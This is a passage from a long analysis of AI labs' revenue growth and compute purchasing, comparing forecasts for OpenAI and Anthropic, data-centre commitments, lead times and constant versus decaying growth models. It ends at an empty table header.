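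Using the conditional figure to forecast AI progress is also circular, because the lab needs the compute to build the agents that are supposed to pay for it. The same was true of forecasts based on Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster. The breakdown can show that a lab with such agents could afford the chips, but not that a lab is likely to build such agents.

### Coding agents and token sales

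OpenAI's total revenue has so far kept up with the breakdown. Steady growth from $6.6 billion to $94.5 billion would have brought its run rate to about $40 billion by the end of September 2026, and the actual figure was close to $50 billion. OpenAI's run rate had grown about sevenfold since early 2025, while Anthropic's had grown about eightyfold by the end of October.

The main new source of revenue was coding, one of FutureSearch's five kinds of agent. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, to about $10 billion, which FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* attributes to demand from companies and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Enterprise revenue doubled and consumer revenue grew by 20%. These figures imply that each brought in about $5 billion that quarter, or $20 billion a year, so both had already passed their figures for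 mid-2027.

Some of that enterprise revenue belongs in the agents row. On a steady path, agent revenue would have reached about $10 billion a year by August 2026, so it was on schedule if agents accounted for half of OpenAI's enterprise sales. It would still have to grow sixfold by mid-2027 to reach $62.6 billion.

FutureSearch was wrong about how labs would sell agents. Schwarz thought it "very implausible" that API revenue could reach $10 billion, and saw Anthropic's dependence on the API as a weakness. The Information reported that most of Anthropic's revenue came from developers using its API, while nearly all of OpenAI's came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic then grew faster than OpenAI. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put the company's run rate at $47 billion, 80% of it from businesses. If even a quarter of the total came from API sales, API revenue was above $10 billion a year.

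FutureSearch's mistake was to treat agents and tokens as separate products. A coding agent uses tokens at every step as it reads files, writes code, runs tests and tries again. A developer can pay for this with a monthly subscription or by the token. FutureSearch was right that competition lowers the price of a token, but revenue still rises if usage grows faster than the price falls. Use of OpenAI's API grew sevenfold during 2024, so prices would have had to fall by 86% to keep revenue flat.

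Price competition also weakens the argument from wages. FutureSearch reports that OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6, half Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5, to win back business customers. OpenAI set that price in response to a competitor, and a programmer's salary matters mainly because it makes customers willing to buy so many tokens.

The breakdown also had no row for advertising. OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $11 billion in 2027, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2027 figure would be about a tenth of the $100 billion. FutureSearch is less optimistic, expecting a run rate of $1.8 billion in December 2026.

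Randaly's expectation that better AI would be slow to produce revenue has not held up well. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed more slowly than in the scenario, but that the leading lab's revenue is ahead of the scenario's.

### How the forecasts moved

A question on the forecasting website Metaculus concerns something closer to OpenBrain than to OpenAI alone. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) opened in June 2025 and covers revenue in 2027. An early copy on Metaculus shows an average forecast of 82.5%, but it had only two participants, too few to mean much. The forecast was probably near 45% in early September, since Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 45.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) used that level as its threshold. About a week later, it was 51% with 118 forecasters, according to the related questions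 listed beside will_aldred's *When will the first company with a market cap above the given* (2024).

By the end of October, 141 forecasters put the chance at 54%. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted that the company might reach $100 billion in 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). The forecasters' 54% was far higher than FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI that May, partly because any of three labs could meet the target. The target now looks easy to reach. Anthropic would meet it if its average run rate in 2027 were 23% above October's level, while Dean's $140 billion would require an average 73% above that level.

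FutureSearch has raised its own forecast for OpenAI several times. These are its medians for the run rate in mid-2027, beside the latest reported run rate at the time:

| Date of forecast | Latest run rate | Forecast for mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $8 billion | $39 billion |
| June 2026 | $25 billion | $42 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $64.5 billion |
| November 2026 | about $50 billion | $95 billion |

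FutureSearch's latest median almost exactly matches the total in the original table, which it had once considered less than 10% likely. Its 80% range is now $64 billion to $145 billion. It starts from an estimated $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026 and assumes growth of 20–25% a quarter after that, well below the roughly 70% it reports for the third quarter. The June forecast was too low because OpenAI's run rate had stayed near $25 billion since February and FutureSearch expected it to grow only 1.7x over the following year, when in fact it doubled in about four months.

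## OpenAI's trillion-dollar commitments and the delay before capacity arrives

A new data centre usually takes well over a year to build, so a lab that waited for revenue before ordering compute would get the compute too late. Labs therefore sign purchase commitments (contracts to buy or rent capacity in future years) based on the revenue they expect to have by then. In 2025 OpenAI announced more than $1 trillion of commitments, when its revenue was about $13 billion a year. Ma reported that when a podcast host asked Sam Altman how the company could afford this, Altman called it a "forward bet" on steep revenue growth.

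### The contracts announced in 2025

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March to September | not disclosed | up to $22 billion | to 2029 |
| Oracle | July | up to 4.5 GW | over $300 billion | five years |
| Nvidia | September | at least 10 GW | up to $100 billion, invested by Nvidia in OpenAI | first gigawatt in late 2026 |
| AMD | October | 6 GW | about $90 billion | first gigawatt in late 2026 |
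| Broadcom | October | 10 GW | about $350 billion, at $35 billion per gigawatt | first chips in late 2026 |
| Microsoft | October | not disclosed | $250 billion | not disclosed |
| Amazon | November | hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | $38 billion | seven years |

The Oracle contract is part of Stargate, a building programme for which OpenAI and its partners promised 10 gigawatts and $500 billion in January 2025. By September, OpenAI (2025) counted nearly 7 gigawatts of planned Stargate capacity. Two of the sites in that total, which OpenAI was developing with the Japanese investment company SoftBank, could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months.

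The values add up to $1.15 trillion, or $1.05 trillion without the $100 billion that Nvidia would invest in OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced the Nvidia deal only as a letter of intent, with Nvidia investing in stages as each gigawatt came into use. The rows can also overlap, since Oracle buys Nvidia chips for the data centres it rents to OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom gave a price for their deal, so the $350 billion is an outside estimate.

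Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's own total was higher, at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts. That is $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the roughly $50 billion it costs to build one, so the total looks like the construction cost of the data centres. Suppliers would pay much of this first and recover it from OpenAI over many years. Assuming a five-year life, the required-revenue formula gives about $740 billion a year for an investment of that size.

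### What OpenAI cut and added in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, compared this with the earlier $1.4 trillion. The new figure is less than half the old one, but the $1.4 trillion covered "the coming years" with no end date, so some of the difference may be spending after 2030 rather than a cut.

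In the same month, Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI instead of investing the $100 billion it had planned, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Amazon invested $50 billion, and OpenAI signed new compute agreements with Nvidia and Amazon, which it announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

According to FutureSearch, OpenAI also cancelled projects in Britain, Norway and Lordstown, Ohio. In September 2025 OpenAI had said that Lordstown, one of the two SoftBank sites, was on track to open in 2026. OpenAI and its partners also abandoned a plan to expand the main Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, towards 2 gigawatts, which leaves it at about 1.2.

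In a July presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. This is 43% more than its February figure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though the July figure may include types of infrastructure that the February one left out.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730 billion in November 2026, which falls between the two plans. Oracle and Microsoft account for three-quarters of that total. It counts every contract at its full stated value, even those that state only a maximum, so OpenAI could spend less than $730 billion and still honor every contract.

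### Projected revenue and compute spending

Brockman expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). At that level, spending would have grown by an average of 2.3x a year over nine years, and by about 3x in the last year.

The two plans give only five-year totals for compute, so the 2030 compute figures below assume that spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows by a constant factor each year to reach each plan's total.

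| | 2025 | 2026 | 2030, February plan | 2030, July plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13 billion | $36 billion | over $280 billion | $350 billion |
| Compute spending | $16 billion | $50 billion | about $220 billion | about $365 billion |
| Revenue multiple | 1.25 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

Spending grows 1.45x a year in the February plan and 1.65x in the July plan, so both imply a sharp slowdown from 2026. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, even the July plan would increase OpenAI's computing power by only about 2.1x a year, compared with about 4x in 2024 and 2025. If spending instead kept tripling every year through 2030, as it has recently, the budget for that year would be about $4 trillion, eleven times what the July plan implies.

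The July plan leaves little room for disappointing revenue. If revenue grows steadily at 1.77x a year, from $36 billion to $350 billion, it will total about $760 billion over the five years, nearly $100 billion less than the compute bill. OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash in that time, which would leave about $36 billion a year for staff and everything else. That is twice what it spent on them in 2025, when its total costs were $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). If revenue grew 1.5x a year instead and spending stayed the same, the cash needed would double to more than $560 billion. OpenAI could delay some of these payments by having partners pay for data centres upfront, but it would still owe them rent.

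On the same steady path, revenue would be $64 billion in 2027 and pass $100 billion in 2028. Revenue would now have to grow 2.8x in a year to reach the $100 billion that Altman suggested for 2027.

OpenAI's run rate doubled between the spring and September of 2026 but was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly results were almost 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI had expected a run rate of about $70 billion by the end of the year, which would now require 40% growth in one month. Even with a flat fourth quarter, its 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion, close to the $36 billion in the July plan.

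Outsiders cannot yet check the $50 billion of compute spending directly. OpenAI's quarterly revenue and adjusted operating losses imply total costs of about $21 billion in the third quarter (based on figures in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and about $50 billion for the first nine months. If fourth-quarter costs match the third quarter's, compute would account for 70% of the year's costs, up from 47% in 2025. That share is possible for a company adding data centres so quickly, but some of the compute spending may be advance payments that will appear as costs in later years.

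### Revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published three years of capacity and revenue figures in January 2026. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| End of year | Capacity | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

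In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. She also described a loop in which compute improves the models, better models bring in revenue, and that revenue pays for more compute.

The figures fit her explanation and the opposite one equally well. If OpenAI could find customers for everything its chips produced, and each gigawatt could serve $10 billion of demand, revenue would be $10 billion per gigawatt because compute limits sales. If demand instead depended only on how good the models are, and OpenAI rented a gigawatt for every $10 billion that customers spent, revenue would determine compute, but the table would look the same.

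An unexpected extra gigawatt of compute would raise OpenAI's revenue by $10 billion if compute limits its sales, but would leave revenue unchanged if demand is the limit. No such unexpected increase occurred in the three years covered, when compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. A third factor could also have driven both. For example, investors enthusiastic about AI could have paid for data centres and for the free products that attract subscribers.

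Events in 2026 suggest that compute alone does not determine revenue. After staying flat in the spring, OpenAI's revenue run rate began to grow quickly again. A Bloomberg report cited by Dina attributes this growth to new models, price cuts and a push into AI agents. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by 80%, although its engineers had recently cut the cost of serving models by only 20%. A company that could already sell everything its chips produced would have little reason to cut a price so far. But compute may well have limited sales in earlier years, and it could do so again.

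Friar has described the reverse influence, writing in July in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company uses revenue, customer commitments and the utilisation of its existing chips to decide what to build.

The ratio also varies between companies and over time. Anthropic earned about $6.5 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2025. Some forecasters expected it to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Even if it already had 6 gigawatts in October, its run rate of $81 billion would be $13.5 billion per gigawatt, more than twice the 2025 figure.

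Revenue of $10 billion per gigawatt may not cover the cost of that gigawatt. If OpenAI's capacity grew smoothly during 2025, it averaged about 1.1 gigawatts. On that average, OpenAI spent about $14.5 billion on compute per gigawatt and recognised about $11.5 billion of revenue.

At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion, which is within the range of OpenAI's projections for 2030, so its long-term plans look consistent. But if OpenAI used planned capacity to project revenue, or the reverse, that consistency is not evidence that customers will spend that much.

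### The stages of lead time

Lead time is the delay between deciding to buy capacity and being able to use it. For a new data centre, this delay has four main stages.

| Stage | Work involved | Reported duration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order and packaging | Factories make the processors and join them to high-speed memory | about a year in 2024 |
| Power connection | Utilities or on-site plants supply electricity through transformers | up to five years for transformers in some regions |
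| Construction | Builders put up the data centre and its cooling | 18 to 36 months from groundbreaking to operation |
| Installation | Technicians connect and test the chips | about three months in early 2025, weeks by the end of that year |

The durations for transformers and construction come from FutureSearch. The installation times come from Epoch AI's reporting on CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The figure for chips is Aschenbrenner's from 2024. Chip rental prices have risen in 2026, a sign of tight supply, so there is little reason to think the wait has become much shorter.

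A company can do most of this work in parallel, so the slowest stage largely determines the total. Suppose chips take 12 months, the building 18 and transformers 30, and installation takes one month once everything is ready. The data centre opens after 31 months, and finishing the building sooner would make no difference. If the developer had ordered the transformers a year earlier, before it had a customer, the lab would wait only 19 months. An 18-month lead time is therefore realistic only when someone has already arranged the power supply.

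Oracle's Texas sites suggest that a gigawatt of capacity may take nearly three years from contract to completion. Oracle delivered the first chips to Abilene in June 2025 and described the campus as nearly complete 17 months later. Oracle and OpenAI can therefore truthfully describe a site as operating long before it provides a full gigawatt. The two companies agreed on their larger contract in July 2025, and in November 2026 Oracle said that the first chips for Shackelford, its next gigawatt-scale site, would arrive within weeks, about 17 months after the contract. If Shackelford also takes 17 months to fill, it will be complete in about May 2028.

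FutureSearch reports that about 40% of the American data centres planned for 2026 are behind schedule. Its median forecast for OpenAI's capacity in December 2027 is 8.2 gigawatts across all suppliers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Reaching 12 gigawatts, for example, would require capacity to grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, compared with about 2.1x a year for 8.2 gigawatts.

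A lab can get compute much faster by renting chips that are already running, but it may have to pay more. In May 2026 Anthropic, which was short of capacity, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 contains about 300,000 H100e. If the whole payment were for that site, each H100e would cost $5.70 an hour, about twice the usual short-term rent, but the actual price is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. Such deals do not add to the world's supply, so the industry still has to wait for new data centres.

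### Ordering for revenue 18 months ahead

Suppose a lab expects revenue to triple each year and its lead time is 18 months, or 1.5 years. It orders enough capacity for

3<sup>1.5</sup> = 5.2 times today's revenue.

If revenue only doubles each year, it will be 2<sup>1.5</sup> = 2.8 times today's level when the capacity arrives. The lab will have 5.2 / 2.8 = 1.8 times the capacity it needs. If revenue could grow 7.5x a year, customers would want 20.5 times today's amount, and the lab would have only a quarter of what it needs. In general,

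capacity / need = (expected growth factor / actual growth factor)<sup>lead time in years</sup>

This assumes that the lab needs the same amount of compute per dollar of revenue throughout. For a lab that expects 3x growth, the ratio of capacity to need is:

| Actual growth | 6-month lead time | 18-month lead time | 36-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 3x a year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
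| 7.5x a year | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The same mistake about growth is fairly harmless over six months but could bankrupt a lab over three years.

A lab with a run rate of $20 billion and 2 gigawatts, about OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, would need 10.4 gigawatts after 18 months if its revenue grew 3x a year. If it commits to that capacity but revenue only doubles each year, its run rate reaches $57 billion and it needs only 5.7 gigawatts. At the $10 billion to $12 billion a year that SemiAnalysis estimated it costs to rent a gigawatt, the unused 4.7 gigawatts would cost the lab about $50 billion a year, nearly all of its revenue. If demand instead grew 7.5x a year, customers would be willing to spend $411 billion a year, but the lab could serve only $104 billion of it. It would not be paying for unused chips, but many of the customers it turned away would go to competitors.

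Labs have some room to adjust, because they also use compute for research and training. A lab with too much capacity can run more experiments, which may improve its next model but bring in no immediate revenue. A lab with too little can move chips from research to customers. If half its chips normally serve customers, moving the rest would double what it could sell. A lab with a quarter of the capacity it needs could then meet half of customer demand, but it would have to stop developing new models.

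OpenAI's revenue shows how quickly a reasonable order for compute can turn out to be too small or too large. In early 2025 its run rate was about $7 billion. If it had ordered capacity then for 3x annual growth, it would have had enough for a $36 billion run rate by September 2026. The actual run rate was $50 billion, so OpenAI would have had about 73% of the capacity it needed. An order placed on the same assumption in September 2025, when the run rate was $13 billion, would provide enough for $68 billion in March 2027. FutureSearch's forecast implies a run rate of about $80 billion by then, which would leave OpenAI 16% short. If the run rate instead stays at November's $50 billion, OpenAI would have a third more capacity than it needs.

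Today's revenue is therefore a poor predictor of next year's compute capacity. Most data centres that open in 2027 depend on orders from 2025 and early 2026, so contracts and construction sites provide better evidence for that year. Revenue in 2026 has more influence on capacity in 2028 and later.

### Contract terms that soften the error

A lab can reduce the risk by placing a firm order for some capacity and taking an option on the rest, which gives it the right but not the obligation to buy later. The lab in the example could order 5.7 gigawatts, enough for 2x growth, and take an option on another 4.7. If revenue only doubled each year, the lab would let the option lapse and have no surplus. The option would need to cover far more capacity to help with 7.5x growth, and the supplier would want a fee for keeping land and power available.

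If chips take a year to arrive, the lab also has only six months after the original order to decide whether to use the option. By then its run rate will have grown from $20 billion to $28 billion at the slower pace, or $35 billion at the faster one. Revenue often grows too unevenly for six months of data to show which pace the lab is on. In May 2026, after a flat spring, a cautious manager at OpenAI might have declined extra capacity just before the run rate doubled.

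Staged delivery lets a lab postpone its largest expense, the chips and servers, which account for 56% of a data centre's cost in Lee and Greenbaum's figures. The lab can secure a large site with power first, then order the chips a year before it needs them. If the building is large enough, the chip order depends on a 12-month forecast. A lab that expects 3x growth and gets 2x will then have 1.5 times the chips it needs instead of 1.8 times. If it gets 7.5x growth, it will have 40% of the chips it needs instead of 25%.

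Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that the company commits money "in tranches against real demand signals" and keeps its contracts flexible across suppliers and types of hardware. The AMD deal is also staged. OpenAI receives the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares in steps, starting with the first gigawatt and continuing as purchases approach 6 gigawatts. If OpenAI buys less, it loses the right to some of those shares, which gives it a reason to keep buying even if demand is weak.

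According to AIStockWire, most of OpenAI's contract value has no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total it could avoid paying. A forecaster should treat the $730 billion as neither a minimum nor a firm plan. Short contracts are simpler to leave, because the buyer can decline to renew them. Microsoft recently did this with a contract for computing capacity it rented from Oracle and has been switching that capacity off, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).

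These terms shift the risk to someone else without removing it. If OpenAI uses less of Oracle's capacity than planned, Oracle still has to repay the money it raised to build the data centres. Some suppliers have their own protection, such as Nvidia's promise to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell (Constellation Research, *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers*). Nvidia would then be paying for unused chips when it was probably also selling fewer new ones.

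A lab can also sublet surplus capacity if its contract allows this. xAI's deal with Anthropic is similar, although xAI owns its data centres. Subletting recovers most of the cost when chips are scarce, but a lab is most likely to have a surplus when demand is weak across the industry and rents are falling. If the lab in the example had agreed to pay $2.35 an hour for an H100 and could sublet it for only $1.70, the rate on one-year contracts in October 2025, it would recover 72% of its costs and still lose about $15 billion a year on its surplus of 4.7 gigawatts.

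## Epoch AI's projection that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI: constant or slowing growth

A lab that orders data centres 18 months ahead has to judge how long its current growth will last. It can assume a constant exponential, in which revenue grows by the same factor every year, or decaying growth, in which the factor falls over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI used constant exponentials to estimate when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's. Anthropic overtook OpenAI within about two months, so the projection can already be compared with the outcome.

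### The two trend lines

Epoch AI took run rates from its database of company disclosures and press reports, starting when each company first reported $1 billion. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each company's run rate, which assumes a constant growth rate. The fitted growth was 3.4x a year for OpenAI (90% interval 3.3x to 3.6x) and 10x a year for Anthropic (8x to 12x). The lines met in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

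If OpenAI starts at revenue *R*<sub>O</sub> and grows by a factor *g*<sub>O</sub> each year, and Anthropic starts at *R*<sub>A</sub> and grows by *g*<sub>A</sub>, the time until they meet is

years to crossing = ln(*R*<sub>O</sub> / *R*<sub>A</sub>) / ln(*g*<sub>A</sub> / *g*<sub>O</sub>).

Round starting values of $20 billion for OpenAI and $10 billion for Anthropic at the beginning of 2026 closely reproduce the result. Anthropic would catch up after ln 2 / ln(10/3.4) = 0.64 years, in late August, at a run rate of $44 billion. With these starting values, varying the two growth rates within their ranges would only move the date between mid-July and mid-November. Most of the 14-month interval therefore presumably comes from uncertainty about the level of each company's revenue trend.

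Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth was already slowing. A trend line with a bend in July 2025 fitted its revenue better than a straight one, and showed growth of only 7x a year after the bend. A statistical test that penalises the extra complexity still favoured the bent line by 7 to 1. At 7x a year, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in December 2026.

The companies expected much slower growth. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for revenue growth of about 2.2x in 2026, and Anthropic for 4x or less. At those rates and from the same starting values, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the end of February 2027. In its newsletter, Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends an aggressive way to forecast revenue. One reader thought the extrapolation was too generous to Anthropic and predicted that its revenue would grow 3x to 5x, because OpenAI's improved coding agent would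 win customers back.

### The crossing in March 2026

Muppidi's *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth* reports run rates of $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic at the end of February 2026. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. About a week later, Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion. If Anthropic grew smoothly between its two figures, it passed OpenAI in late March, about five months before Epoch AI's central date but within its interval.

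The crossing came early because OpenAI fell below its trend and Anthropic rose above its own. In early April, OpenAI was roughly a tenth below its trend value of about $27 billion, and Anthropic was about 65% above its trend value of about $18 billion. Their revenues crossed at around $25 billion, far below the projected $43 billion.

OpenAI disputed that Anthropic was ahead. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo to employees that Anthropic overstated its run rate by about $8 billion by recording sales through cloud platforms on a gross basis. Subtracting that amount would have left Anthropic at $22 billion, still behind OpenAI.

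The $8 billion looks too high. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances put the effect of switching methods at 6–10% of revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The platforms' cut in 2025 was within that range, at about 7.5% of revenue, according to Anthropic's prospectus. For their cut to reach $8 billion on the same share of sales, the platforms would have had to keep 57 cents of each dollar instead of 16. The Information also judged in April that Anthropic was probably ahead after allowing for the difference.

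Even Dresser's figure would have moved the crossing by only about a month, because Anthropic was growing so much faster than OpenAI. If Anthropic's comparable revenue was 27% below its announced run rate, it needed an announced run rate of $34 billion to pass OpenAI's $25 billion. Smooth growth from $30 billion in early April to $65 billion at the end of July would have reached that level before the end of April.

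Measured by recognised revenue, Anthropic overtook OpenAI later, in the second quarter. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). OpenAI's was about $5.7 billion, calculated from Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*, which reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, which would exceed OpenAI's even if reduced by 27%.

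Epoch AI was right about which company would be ahead by the end of 2026, but the crossing is weak evidence for the growth rates behind that prediction. Anthropic could have caught up through a single burst of sales, or because OpenAI had stalled. The run rates at the end of October are a better test. The projections below use the same round starting values, and the totals use unrounded figures.

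| Run rate at the end of October 2026 | Epoch AI's trends | Companies' own growth forecasts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $32 billion | $81 billion |
| OpenAI | $55 billion | $39 billion | about $50 billion |
| Combined | $124 billion | $70 billion | about $131 billion |

The constant-growth projections were more accurate than the companies' forecasts for both labs, with a combined error of only about 6%. Anthropic had expected a run rate of $28 billion to $32 billion at the end of the year and reached the lower figure by early April. The slowdown that Epoch AI had found in July 2025 also led to a poor projection. At the slower rate of 7x a year, Anthropic would have had a run rate of $51 billion in October. The slowdown in late 2025 was temporary, which is a reason for caution about later signs of slowing.

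For OpenAI, which forecast was more accurate depends heavily on the month. At the end of October, the trend line was clearly closer to the company's actual run rate than the path implied by its own budget. By the end of November, the run rate was still about $50 billion, while the trend line had risen to $61 billion and the budget path to $41 billion, so the two forecasts were about equally wrong.

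### The two companies combined

In August 2026, You and Bye added the two labs' run rates together so that sales moving from one lab to the other would not count as growth.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth factor, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7x |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5x |

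The last figure annualises growth of 3.5x over about seven and a half months and is sensitive to the exact dates. Growth was 8.7x a year if the $105 billion figure is for the end of July, when Anthropic's latest run rate was reported, and 6.8x if it is for late August.

Some of the acceleration would have happened even if each company had kept growing at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. On Epoch AI's February trend lines, combined revenue would have reached $84 billion by mid-August, raising its growth rate from 4.7x to 5.3x a year. The rest of the acceleration came from Anthropic growing faster than its trend line.

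Growth may have been slowing over the course of 2026. You and Bye note that the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Those are rates of about 11x and 8x a year. From mid-August to the end of October, the total rose from $105 billion to $131 billion, or about 3x a year. They warn against taking such short-term rates literally because the reported amounts and dates are too uncertain.

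Annualising growth from a short period can mislead forecasters, as OpenAI's 2026 revenue shows. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, which annualises to 1.9x. In the third quarter it grew nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That annualises to 5x. Its run rate then stayed flat for two months, which annualises to 1x.

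The combined series also leaves out Google. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes part of OpenAI's flat autumn to the poor reception of its new model and reports that Google's latest model was gaining market share. If customers move from OpenAI to Google, growth in the two-company total slows even though the industry's growth does not. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the generative AI industry's run rate in June, so the two labs make up most of the market but by no means all of it.

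### Diffusion, thresholds and stacked S-curves

You and Bye initially expected growth to slow as the labs approach the size of the largest companies, from 3x a year to 2x, then to 1.5x, and eventually to the 20–30% a year of mature technology companies. Very few technology companies have more than doubled their revenue in a year after passing $1 billion. The growth rate rose in 2025 and again in 2026, which was therefore a surprise, and they consider two explanations.

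One explanation is that coding agents became useful enough in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to temporarily speed up revenue growth. ChatGPT had a similar effect at OpenAI, where revenue went from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to about 3x in 2024. The other explanation is that AI is on its way to automating much of the economy, and will not saturate its market as earlier technologies did.

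The two explanations lead to different forecasts because new users and better models affect revenue differently. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology to more people and more uses. It follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as most likely customers have adopted it. In the simplest version, the logistic curve,

growth rate = early growth rate × (1 − revenue / ceiling),

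where both rates are logarithmic and the ceiling is the revenue at which the market is full. If a product at first grows 3x a year, its growth is still 2.7x when revenue reaches a tenth of the ceiling. It is 1.7x at half the ceiling and 1.1x at nine-tenths. The difference between 3x and 2.7x is too small to see in press reports of revenue, so early data give almost no indication of where the ceiling is.

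A new capability can start another S-curve on top of the old one. Suppose that over four years a lab's annual revenue from chatbots is $10 billion, $20 billion, $28 billion and $32 billion, while its revenue from coding agents is $1 billion, $7.5 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion. Total revenue grows 2.5x in each of the first two intervals and 1.9x in the last, while chatbot growth falls from 2x to 1.1x. A forecaster with only the totals would see steady growth for the first two intervals and miss the slowdown in chatbots. Keeping total growth at 2.5x after that would take a third product.

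The disagreement is therefore about how many useful thresholds lie ahead and how soon labs will reach them. You and Bye suggest that the next ones could be agents able to handle large projects or to automate office work outside programming. Total revenue can stay close to an exponential for years if each threshold opens a new market, but customers may pay no more for later models that mostly do the same jobs a little better. Past revenue can't settle the question because it reflects only the thresholds that labs have already crossed.

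Diffusion could still add a lot of revenue without better models. You and Bye argue that if the two labs earn more than $300 billion a year by August 2027 and AI capabilities then stop improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. They do not show how they get from one figure to the other, but their claim implies that existing models would have reached less than a third of their eventual market by August 2027.

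### Constant and decaying growth curves

A constant exponential needs only a starting revenue *R*<sub>0</sub> and a yearly growth factor *g*. After *t* years,

*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

Decaying growth is easier to write with the logarithmic growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Growth of 3x a year is a logarithmic rate of ln 3 = 1.10. If the rate starts at *r*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks continuously at a rate *k*, it is *r*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> at time *t*. Summing it from the start until time *t* gives the logarithm of total growth, so

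*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> × exp[(*r*<sub>0</sub>/*k*)(1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>)].

As time passes, *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> approaches zero and revenue approaches a ceiling of *R*<sub>0</sub> × exp(*r*<sub>0</sub>/*k*). Constant exponential growth has no ceiling, and in You and Bye's naive extrapolation of 3x growth, revenue reaches the size of the world economy in about six years.

The table starts from the two labs' combined $105 billion in August 2026. The first row keeps growth at 3x a year, and the second uses yearly factors of 3, 2 and 1.5. In the third, the logarithmic rate starts at ln 3 and halves each year, so *k* = ln 2 = 0.69.

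| Growth assumption | August 2027 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
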